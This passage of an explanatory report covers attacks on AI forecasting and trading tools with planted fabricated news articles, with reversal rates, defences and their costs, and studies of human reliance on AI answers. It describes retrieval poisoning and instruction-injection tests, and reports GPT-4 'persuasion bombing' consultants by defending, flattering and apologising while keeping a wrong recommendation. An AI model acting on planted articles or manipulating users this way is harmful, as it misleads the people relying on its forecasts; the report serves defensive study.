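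Averaging gives some protection. With the article placed in their search results, the Bridgewater design reversed 54% of opposing share forecasts, compared with 80% for single-search tools running the same models. Most of the gain came from each agent reading about 22 passages instead of five, so the false one made up less of what it read. But the choice of model mattered more than the design, and both large systems reversed more than 90% when running Grok 4.20.

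Genuine news can also keep a fabricated article out of search results. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, searches found the false article only 5% of the time because so many real price reports ranked above it. The questions most exposed to fabricated articles are therefore likely to be those that few reliable outlets cover, where propaganda sites fill the gap.

The study attacked its own versions of the two companies' systems, not the live ones. These versions searched archives of 3,000 to 4,500 passages instead of the web, and the companies may have safeguards that they haven't described. A planted article might be much harder to find among billions of pages, so the 90% figure is less certain than the reversal rates. But size alone may not offer much protection, since the tools' searches still returned 84% of the planted articles in Lu and Zhang's far larger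 archive.

A fabricated article has less effect on forecasts that look further ahead. On a set of ForecastBench questions about share prices, single-search tools given the article directly reversed 72% of the forecasts that had opposed it when the question covered the next seven days, and 54% when it covered the next 30. The rate fell from 53% to 38% for the Bridgewater design and from 95% to 39% for the xAI design. This makes sense because one day's news is less informative about a price a month away. A trader or an insurer who acts within days is therefore more exposed than a company planning for next year, which would also have more time to learn that the story was false.

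### Why the models believe it

A high reversal rate doesn't in itself show bad reasoning. If a regulator really had fined a company billions, a good forecaster would change the forecast for its shares.

Suppose a tool gives a merger a 30% chance and then finds a report that regulators have approved it. If the report is true, the chance is 80%, and if it is false, the chance is still 30%. When g is the probability that the report is genuine, the forecast should be

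0.30 + 0.50 × g

If 80% of such reports are genuine, the forecast should rise above 50%, to 70%. It should stay below 50% only if fewer than 40% are genuine. Following the news is the right policy when fakes are rare, and an attacker exploits that.

The models had trouble telling fabricated news from genuine news. Zhang and Stadie showed four models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one in 1,000 retrieved passages were false, this check would flag it and more than 450 genuine ones. The models can't have learned about events after their training ended, so true and false news about those events looks equally unfamiliar to them.

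The models did better when told that exactly one of five passages was false, and picked the right one 94% of the time. The false articles therefore differed from real news in some way the models could detect. But a forecasting tool isn't told how many of its passages are false, and usually none are.

The forecasting process also didn't check whether the event had happened. With a single search, the false event was the stated reason for 95% of the attacked forecasts, and only 6% of the explanations expressed any doubt about it. The supervisor in the Bridgewater design did better. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted in its explanation that the event rested on one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's answer replaces the average only when it reports high confidence, and doubt about a source doesn't produce high confidence. Its answer replaced the average in 10 of 300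 runs. When the system ran its own searches, this happened in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those replacements moved the forecast towards the false article.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

A user might expect a tool's record to get worse if someone were feeding it false news. On the 183 share questions it didn't. The table shows how often single-search tools predicted the right direction, with the false article placed in front of them:

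| Direction the article pushed | Questions | Correct without the article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The researchers chose each article's direction without knowing what the price would do, so the direction was right about half the time. The large losses and large gains cancelled out. The tool had become roughly as accurate as the attacker, and anyone who acted on its forecasts was in effect acting on the attacker's guesses.

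The cancellation was so neat partly because the tool was right only 48% of the time without any attack, no better than tossing a coin. If a tool that was normally right 70% of the time had followed the same articles, its average accuracy would have dropped noticeably.

False articles can even improve a tool's average score. In Lu and Zhang's study, where 85% of the questions resolved No, articles pushing towards No improved the basic tool's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22, while articles pushing towards Yes worsened it to 0.45.

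Both experiments attacked every question, but a real attacker would probably care about only one or two. As with a poisoned model, one or two bad forecasts among hundreds barely change the average Brier score, so a monthly accuracy report would look normal even if a customer lost a great deal by relying on one of them. To catch this, a buyer has to check the evidence behind the individual forecasts that matter.

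### Contradictory articles

An attacker might only want to make a forecast useless, for example by planting two false articles that contradict each other. A careful forecaster who could verify neither should treat them as roughly cancelling out and return to its earlier view. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 share questions and found that the models hardly hedged.

Without false articles, 68% of the forecasts predicted a price change too small for a user to act on. That share fell to 30% with one false article and 31% with two contradictory ones. With both articles, the typical forecast was almost twice as large as the original, but the direction had become unpredictable. It matched the first article 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article was alone.

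When both articles were present, 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about the direction. One likely reason is that no fixed step turns the explanation into the number, so a model can mention the conflict without making its forecast smaller. Single-search tools also make only one forecast, so opposite conclusions can't cancel out in an average.

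The contradictory articles partly cancelled each other out in the Bridgewater design, which averages ten forecasts. But the system still produced more forecasts large enough to act on than it did without false news.

This result may be specific to share prices. The tools had to name a single expected return, so they could not report that a large move, up or down, had become likely. Nobody has tested whether a model asked for a probability would fall back to 50%. Users cannot infer from a confident forecast that the sources agreed.

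### Trading agents

Several studies have fed false news to trading agents, AI systems that decide whether to buy, sell or hold. These agents have more information than most forecasting tools because they also receive prices, and the results vary much more.

Wang and Saxena found the largest effect. False news changed 62% of an AI agent's decisions about 15 US stocks, while no decisions changed in 150 re-runs without it. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed only 14%, so a model that passes security tests for hidden commands may still act on invented facts. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Some kinds of false news had no effect on a larger model, but it still changed 93% of its decisions when the news reported a specific invented event.

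The false news also still changed 74% of decisions when several agents debated as equals, but only 9% in a layered design, in which agents report upwards and one makes the final trade. The false story still appeared in the lower agents' reports, but the final agent usually didn't act on it. This is encouraging if the layered design still responds to true news, but it may simply be less responsive to all news, in which case it would also miss real events.

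In other tests, the agents retrieved a lot of false news, but most of their decisions stayed the same. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of Bitcoin trading. With one attack method, false items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved but changed only 16 of its 60 decisions (27%). With another, they made up 73% of the news and changed just nine decisions. Showing the agent a summary of past prices reduced the first method's figures to 42% of the news and 11 decisions. Unlike someone who can only publish, the attackers learned from the agent's reactions and could alter part of its instructions.

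The false news also did little measurable financial damage. The agent earned 23.5% with no attack, 22.3% under the most effective attack, and between 40% and 53% under the three rival attacks. Two months of trading in one asset is too short a test for returns to show whether the agent's judgement got better or worse, so the higher returns are not evidence that false news is profitable.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) simulated a month of trading in about 100 US stocks. An agent that chose its own steps earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when false stories replaced some of the genuine news. A second agent, which followed a fixed procedure, earned 5.8% with false news and took much less risk, holding most of its money in cash. *TradeTrap* credits the fixed procedure with limiting the damage. That is plausible, but the results table gives no figure for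 the second agent without false news, so readers can't tell how much the false news reduced its return.

These studies and the low reversal rates on sports show that a tool can find a false article without changing its forecast. A false article matters most when it is about the exact event being forecast and the tool has little other information to weigh against it.

### Defences and what they cost

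The two forecasting studies tested three kinds of defence: accepting only listed publishers, removing passages that look false, and splitting the evidence among separate forecasts. Each worked against the basic attack, and each alone proved cheap to defeat. The first row of the table is from Lu and Zhang, with five false articles per question, and the others are from Zhang and Stadie, with one:

| Defence | Reversal without it | Reversal with it | Effect when there is no attack |
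|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted publishers | 74% | 14% | None measured |
| Filter for suspect passages | 74% | 23% | Discards 34% of genuine passages and changes 27% of decisions |
| Archive split among eight forecasts | 82% | 14% | Changes 21% of decisions |
| Filter and split archive together | 20% | 11% | Discards 39% of genuine passages and changes 29% of decisions |

The starting figure in the last row is much lower because the tool had to find the article on its own. Some of the changed decisions are random variation. Rerunning the undefended tool changed 18% of decisions for a single forecast and 9% for the median of eight, so the filter accounted for about 9 percentage points and the split archive for about 12.

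A list of accepted publishers is useful only if a tool can verify who published each article and when. Lu and Zhang accepted only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers in their archive, which stopped articles from unknown websites and left the Brier score unchanged at 0.25. But nothing in the archive verified who had published an article, so false articles carrying an accepted publisher's name were as effective as before. A tool could get verifiable information by fetching each article from the publisher's own website.

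A real newspaper can still print a false article. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles from an Iran-based influence campaign in about a dozen real outlets, supplied under the names of seven invented journalists, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. One reached a local paper, the Port St. Joe Star, through an organisation the paper had worked with for years, and the publisher didn't check the author's identity. A list of approved outlets also excludes small and local ones, which may be the only ones that report on a distant border conflict. The unchanged Brier score is weak evidence that forecasts about such conflicts wouldn't suffer, since most of the test questions came from popular prediction markets.

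Filtering out false articles also removes a lot of real news. In Zhang and Stadie's test, each model judged the passages before forecasting. This filter removed 99.7% of the false articles, but also 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers added as a control. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed that large and kept their direction. A customer who bought a tool because it reads the latest news would lose much of that benefit.

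A subtler kind of false article got past the filter about two-thirds of the time. But it was less persuasive, so with the filter in place the most effective attack reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, down from 74%. Lu and Zhang also tried a filter that needs less computation, which looks for text that is unusually predictable, as AI writing often is. It removed every false article and 5% of genuine ones, but a small change in how the false articles were written restored most of their effect.

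Splitting the evidence between runs relies on taking the median of their answers. Suppose eight runs each search a separate part of the archive, and the false article is in only one part. Seven runs answer 20% and the misled one answers 90%. The mean rises to 29%, but the median stays at 20%. If false articles reach five of the eight runs, the median becomes 90%. The defence fails once an attacker has reached enough of the runs, and a moderately larger attack raised the reversal rate from 15% to 38%. An important true report that only one run finds doesn't move the median either, and the tool's response to genuine new articles fell by about a third.

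Using the filter and the split archive together stopped both of the stronger attacks, keeping reversals at about the level of random variation. The largest attack Zhang and Stadie tried raised the reversal rate to 18%, about twice that level, which counted as defeating the combination under the rule they had set in advance. Against that attack, the combination was no longer clearly better than splitting the archive alone. The defense also takes 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. A bigger obstacle is that a company can only split an archive it owns, and the leading systems search the open web.

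Lu and Zhang's version of the idea, which makes one forecast from each article after the search and takes the median, doesn't have this problem. The reversal rate was 18% with one false article, close to random variation, and 52% with five. Without an attack, the Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.22. That improvement may not carry over to better models, since it came from curbing the small model's tendency to raise its forecast with every extra article. But the method is the only defence in either study that improved ordinary forecasts, and a tool that searches the web could use it.

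Both studies also suggest checking whether independent sources confirm an event, but neither tested this. In the merger example, suppose 80% of such reports are genuine, so the forecast is 70%. A day later, no other outlet has reported the approval. That would happen 10% of the time if the report were genuine and 95% if it were fabricated. The chance that the report is genuine therefore falls to about 30%, and the forecast falls to 45%.

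The supervisor in the Bridgewater design already mentions missing coverage in many attacked runs, so a rule of this kind would only have to make that doubt affect the forecast. It would need to treat copies of one story as a single source. It would also make the tool slower to react to real scoops, which also start with one outlet. For an expensive decision, a company can do the same check by hand. It can find the newest event the forecast depends on, see who else has reported it, and ask the tool for a forecast without it.

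## How people respond to a confident AI answer

An overconfident probability or a planted article does harm only if someone acts on it. The argument about false certainty therefore depends on its third premise, that users rely on a tool's numbers and can't see its faults. Experiments only partly support this premise. In some, people replaced good answers with a chatbot's bad ones, and in others they forecast better with AI or ignored advice that would have helped.

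### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when one's own judgment or a check would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting output that would have improved the decision. Both describe behaviour, which can differ from people's opinion of the tool. Analysis Group (2026) describes a review of research on AI advisers that separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). For example, a manager can doubt a forecast but still put it in the budget without checking it.

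Suppose an analyst and a tool each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 55 | 25 |
| Tool wrong | 10 | 10 |

The analyst gets 65 answers right alone and 80 by always following the tool. Always following it loses ten answers that the analyst had right, and ignoring it loses 25 that the tool had right. An analyst who knew when to follow the tool would get 90 right. If all mistakes cost the same, relying on the tool too little is worse than relying on it too much. But if the ten are wars that the tool missed, at $10 million each, and the 25 are false alarms that the analyst raised, at $1 million each, always following the tool costs $100 million and ignoring it costs $25 million.

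People usually rely too little on human advisers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although moving halfway would have been more accurate. Someone whose first estimate is 20% and whose adviser says 50% would end at 30% instead of 35%. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports a newer study that also found people make too little use of good advice.

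### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then gave a revised forecast.

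*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that managers who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts of Nvidia's share price by $5.11 on average, while those who discussed their forecasts in groups lowered them by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had become more accurate. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT, which had no live market data, extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, that its detailed answers impressed the managers, and that nobody in the discussion groups wanted to look naive.

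The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT made these managers more optimistic, but weak evidence about accuracy, because all 300 were forecasting the same price on the same day. That price evidently ended below most of the forecasts, so any group that had lowered its forecasts would have looked more accurate. If Nvidia's share price had surged, the ChatGPT users would probably have been more accurate.

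The evidence of overconfidence is also indirect. ChatGPT users became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so. The researchers treat decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but some managers may have copied them from ChatGPT. Asking each manager for a range that should contain the price 90% of the time would have been a better test.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, found that people forecast more accurately with help from GPT-4 Turbo, even when it was instructed to be overconfident. In November 2023 they asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to work like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving ranges. A second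 group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third had an older, weaker chatbot instructed not to forecast. Compared with the third group, the average error was 24% lower with the superforecaster version and 28% lower with the overconfident one.

The overconfident assistant gave bad forecasts. When the researchers asked it directly, its refugee forecast was 471% too high, compared with 20% too high for the careful assistant. Yet its users' error on that question was 4% lower than the third group's. Most users probably didn't copy its forecast, or copied it only after some argument. They did clearly worse than the third group on only one question, the dollar-rouble exchange rate, where their error was 16% higher.

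The overconfident assistant's apparent lead over the careful one came from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused it with Bitcoin's price, and the overconfident assistant's users happened to answer higher. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to drop the question, but the ranking without it fits the quality of the two assistants much better.

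Everyone in the trial worked with a chatbot, so the trial doesn't strictly show that AI help beats no help. The researchers think the assistants are unlikely to have done harm overall. The trial also compared participants' errors but not their confidence, so participants could have become both more accurate and overconfident.

### Better individuals, worse groups

An assistant can make individual forecasts more accurate on average and still make the group's forecast worse. Suppose the true value is 100 and three analysts estimate 60, 100 and 150. Their average error is 30, but their median is exactly right. If a shared assistant leads all three to estimate 125, their average error falls to 25, but the median is now off by 25 as well.

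When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant reduced the average individual error, but its group's median forecast had almost twice the error of the third group's. The careful assistant reduced both errors. With all six questions included, the overconfident assistant's group had the most accurate median, so the trial doesn't settle whether overconfident advice makes a group's forecast worse. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate and the crowd less so. A company that averages its analysts' forecasts can avoid this problem by collecting them before anyone sees the tool's answer.

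### Different ways of using the same tool

An average can also hide large differences between users. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 77 people forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three, but each gave their own probability. Some teams had one of four language models, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had used it:

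| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Questioned it and reasoned back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136 (lower is better), barely better than those without it. The nine who used a model to check a prior guess scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time, while the nine who reasoned with it scored almost as well as the market. Even the people who mostly adopted the model's answer scored worse than the weakest of the four models did alone, at 0.071. On these questions, most users would have scored better by relying on the model more.

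The differences between the three styles could easily come from the people rather than their methods. The nine best users scored much higher than the others on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, and both traits also correlated with accuracy among people who had no AI. Ming describes the results as preliminary and plans a larger replication. Until then, the pilot gives reason to doubt that a human check always improves a forecast, but it offers little guidance on which habits to teach.

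### When the AI is wrong and "I don't know" is allowed

Marcoccia and colleagues tested what people do when the AI is almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the web rarely mentions such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. Participants could decline any question. In some versions, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

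| Version | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Stored answers, plus confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Stored answers, no ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with payment and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
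| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with payment and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The most striking drop in "don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, comes from one experiment. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI when there was no payment. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out.

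The confidence ratings are the most direct evidence of false certainty. Without AI, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration. With AI, they rated it at 76 and got 10% right. The averages include questions that people declined to answer, so they rise a little when fewer people decline, but this explains very little of the increase. Even if every "don't know" had a confidence rating of zero, the average for real answers without AI would have been only 36.

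Payment reduced how often participants used the AI, but those with access to it still did worse than those without. In the version with reminders on every question, paid participants asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3 without payment. Those with access to the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, which would lose them about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would lose about 3 cents, and someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would lose nothing.

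Only ten cents was at stake in answering a question about a cartoon turtle, and a professional with a reputation to lose might be more careful. The coders also counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some people who would otherwise have said "don't know" may have guessed tentatively instead, though the high confidence ratings suggest that most did not.

The study also can't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose questions that would make it fail. When they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. If a model is usually right, people who accept its answers just as readily would become more accurate. Nobody has tested whether "don't know" responses would fall as much with such a model. The result matters most when "we don't know" is the best available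 answer, as it may be when a client asks whether a new conflict will start.

### Consultants and GPT-4

Experts can also follow a wrong answer in their own field. In a 2023 experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. When developing and marketing a new product, GPT-4 users completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

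A second task, on brand strategy, required consultants to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. They were right 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its conclusion. The lesson may have made them more willing to use the model without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

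The experiment appeared in a journal in March 2026, but it tested a model from 2023, so its results don't show how often a current model would miss such a clue. They still show that the same people using the same tool can do much better on one task and worse on another, without any sign of which task is which.

### What happens when users challenge the answer

Later work on the consultants suggests that questioning the model, the obvious remedy, can fail. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes an analysis of 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers. They were choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, probably the same brand case. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a figure of 244 consultants, apparently for the wider study.

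GPT-4 usually responded to doubts by defending its conclusion. At first it added statistics and other supporting detail. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered and promised more effort, but kept the same recommendation. When questioned again, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. For instance, it might admit an error, call it minor and present new calculations that led to the same answer. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

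In a short commentary, Downes objects that the model was old, that the case may not have had a correct answer, and that models asked to validate an answer will defend it. The second objection is weak if this was the brand case, because the earlier experiment marked answers to it as right or wrong. The third is more serious, because a consultant who asks "why do you recommend this brand?" is requesting arguments for the brand. Counting persuasive passages also doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, which would require a comparison with a model that answered the same challenges plainly.

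Other models also change their answers too easily when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models stuck to their first answers and became more confident in them, but also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers. Whether a model keeps or changes its answer may therefore depend on how the user phrases the challenge.

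Both habits make a model's reaction to a challenge a poor test of its answer. Suppose a model defends 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones when challenged. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a firm defence should raise that only to 66%. A long defence may leave a user feeling certain, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right. The researchers advise looking up the disputed fact outside the conversation, which provides evidence that the model didn't produce.

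### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how accurate the AI was compared with people working alone. If people follow a tool part of the time, their accuracy moves towards the tool's. The film study used a tool that was nearly always wrong, so accuracy had to fall. In Ming's pilot the models were far better than unaided people, so even people who followed them carelessly improved. Neither result shows what people would do with a tool about as good as they are.

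The effect of wrong AI answers on accuracy also varied. In the film study, AI access reduced the number of correct answers by about two-thirds when there was no payment, and by 40% to 50% when there was. Among the consultants, it reduced the number by 16%, or by 29% after the lesson in prompting. The consultants could compare the AI's answer with their own analysis of the case, while the film viewers had little to compare it with. That could explain the difference, though the studies also differed in their models, tasks and rewards. If that explanation is right, over-reliance will be worst on the subjects users know least about, which are also the subjects on which people are most likely to want a forecasting tool.

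The two studies also used different comparison groups. The managers' experiment compared consulting ChatGPT with talking to colleagues, so it is more relevant to a firm choosing between an AI tool and a meeting. It had no group that reconsidered alone, so part of the gap may reflect a benefit of discussion rather than a harm from AI. The forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues compared a strong chatbot with a weak one, which makes it more relevant to a firm choosing between two tools.

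The studies also covered few separate events. The managers forecast one share price, Schoenegger and colleagues used six outcomes, and Ming used 30 questions.

The age of the models matters most for ordinary questions. GPT-4 and similar models were weak forecasters, but the best systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so people who ignore a tool now lose more accuracy. But good tools may also make people less watchful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A user who has seen a tool succeed 50 times is therefore likely to accept its next forecast, even if that forecast is based on a fabricated article.

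A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a field study of bakeries in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Presumably the shops baked less and sometimes ran out.

### Showing doubt and reasons

When a tool expresses doubt, the warning is useful only if it makes people reject wrong answers more often than right ones. A warning that lowers trust in every answer doesn't help much. In the table of 100 questions, the analyst and the tool disagree on 35. If general doubt led the analyst to overrule the tool on a random half of those, the score would fall from 80 to about 72.

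Hedged language often does not improve people's accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Confidence estimates can also fail to improve accuracy, because people may struggle with the same cases on which the AI has low confidence and so have no better answer of their own.

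Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

- The score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more.
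- Scores for each step also lowered confidence, and they reduced the number of people who checked the web or the links provided.
- Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often.

No display reliably improved accuracy, but with about 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain. The uncertainty scores were also poor, since they were often low when the model was wrong. The drop in checking is still a warning to vendors, because a detailed display can make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

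The wording of a hedge may matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

An AI's stated certainty affects how confident people feel, with or without an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. On a seven-point scale, people's average confidence was 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. The gap was smaller between correct advice (5.82) and incorrect advice (5.68). Both differences are small, but they suggest that a tool's certainty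 influences its users at least as much as its correctness does.

Explanations and sources have mixed effects on how people use AI answers. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help people catch wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

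Interfaces that make people think before accepting an answer can reduce over-reliance, but they take more effort. Ming tried an extreme version with 30 more people, using a chatbot that asked questions and never gave an answer. People who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Users rated the chatbot only 1 or 2 out of 10, so few companies would keep paying for it.

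### Whether to show a range

None of these experiments isolates how a range such as "4% to 12%", an apparent remedy for false certainty, affects people's decisions. The nearest evidence comes from Schoenegger and colleagues, who instructed their careful assistant to give ranges. It did better than their overconfident assistant once they excluded the Bitcoin question. But the two assistants also differed in their use of base rates and the quality of their forecasts, so the ranges may have contributed nothing.

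A company can still benefit from knowing how uncertain a forecast probability is. Suppose it can spend $1 million on a hedge to avoid a $10 million loss. If its AI tool puts the chance of that loss at 8%, it should skip the hedge and accept an expected loss of $800,000. But the 8% might be the average of two equally likely cases, one with a real chance of 4% and the other 12%. Skipping the hedge is still the better choice if the company must decide at once. If it could first find out which case is true, it would buy the hedge only at 12%, and its expected cost would fall to $700,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $100,000 to find out, but it couldn't tell this from the 8% figure alone.

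However, the range has to reflect the real uncertainty. If ten runs all drew on the same false article, a range computed from their spread would be too narrow, and it would make the user more certain than a single figure would have.

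## Safeguards in firms, contracts and regulation

A company that can't make its forecasting tool fully reliable can still control how its staff use the answers, what its suppliers promise and, if it is a bank, how it tests its models. There is little direct evidence on how well these safeguards work for AI forecasts, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on experience with older models.

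### Forecasting before seeing the tool's answer

An analyst who writes down a probability before opening the tool can't later mistake the tool's forecast for their own. The firm can then score both forecasts to see whether the tool improves accuracy. At 15 minutes each, 200 of these initial forecasts would take 50 hours.

It is less clear whether writing down an estimate before consulting the tool improves the final forecast. In Ming's pilot, people who used a model to check a prior guess did poorly, though they may have been weaker forecasters. People also tend to move too little from their first estimate, and writing it down could make them more stubborn. A firm can avoid this by combining the two forecasts with a fixed formula. If the analyst's forecast is 10% and the tool's is 30%, equal weights give 20%, and the firm can change the weights once it has enough results.

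Harford argues that forecasting is useful apart from its accuracy because it makes people think. Someone who has a chatbot write a forecast misses that thinking, just as they would if it wrote an essay for them. A good scenario exercise also makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

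A shipping company whose staff have worked out how the Strait of Hormuz might close will be better prepared if it does, even if their probability estimate was less accurate than the tool's. This is a good reason for staff to make their own forecast, but not for the company to act on it when the tool's forecast is better. The benefit disappears if staff enter any number just to satisfy a rule that requires a forecast.

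### An audit log of 50 forecasts

An audit log records each question, the analyst's forecast, the tool's forecast, the forecast the firm acted on and the outcome. Its main purpose is to catch persistent overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose a firm's log contains 50 forecasts from its tool:

| Stated probability | Average forecast | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | 95% interval for the true rate |
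|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 16 | 3 | 19% | 4% to 46% |
| 20–50% | 35% | 12 | 5 | 42% | 15% to 72% |
| 50–80% | 65% | 12 | 7 | 58% | 28% to 85% |
| 80–100% | 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% |

In every group the outcomes were closer to 50% than the forecasts were, as they would be with an overconfident tool. But each group's interval is very wide and includes the tool's average forecast, so no single group proves the tool is miscalibrated.

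Pooling the groups gives a stronger test. If the tool were calibrated, about 11 of the 50 outcomes should have gone against the side it favoured. Sixteen did, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 6% of the time.

The firm can adjust before it has proof. Suppose it first thought that events in the top group were equally likely to have a true rate of 90% or 70%. Seven out of ten is about 4.6 times as likely at 70% as at 90%, so the firm should now think there is an 82% chance that the true rate is 70%. The next event that the tool rates at 90% then has about a 74% chance of happening.

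The bottom group is less informative, although it matters most for decisions such as the $1 million hedge. Its true rate could be well below or well above the 10% at which the hedge becomes worth buying.

Finding out whether the tool beats the analysts takes even longer. If each forecast equals its group's average, the tool's Brier score is 0.220. Suppose the analysts scored 0.240 (lower is better), and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. After a year of 50 questions, the 95% interval for the true average gap runs from 0.035 in the analysts' favour to 0.075 in the tool's. Distinguishing a gap of 0.02 from chance would take nearly 400 questions, or almost eight years at that rate, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Customers of the same vendor could pool their logs to get an answer sooner.

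### A named person and a trigger point

Deloitte's staff reviewed ChatGPT's output and still missed invented references. A firm can make one person responsible for the sources in each report and require that person to confirm in writing that they opened every source and found the passage that supports the claim. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told Raconteur that errors like those in EY's paper are a problem of governance and accountability, not of AI use alone. Signing won't help much if the person responsible has no time to read the sources or no power to delay publication.

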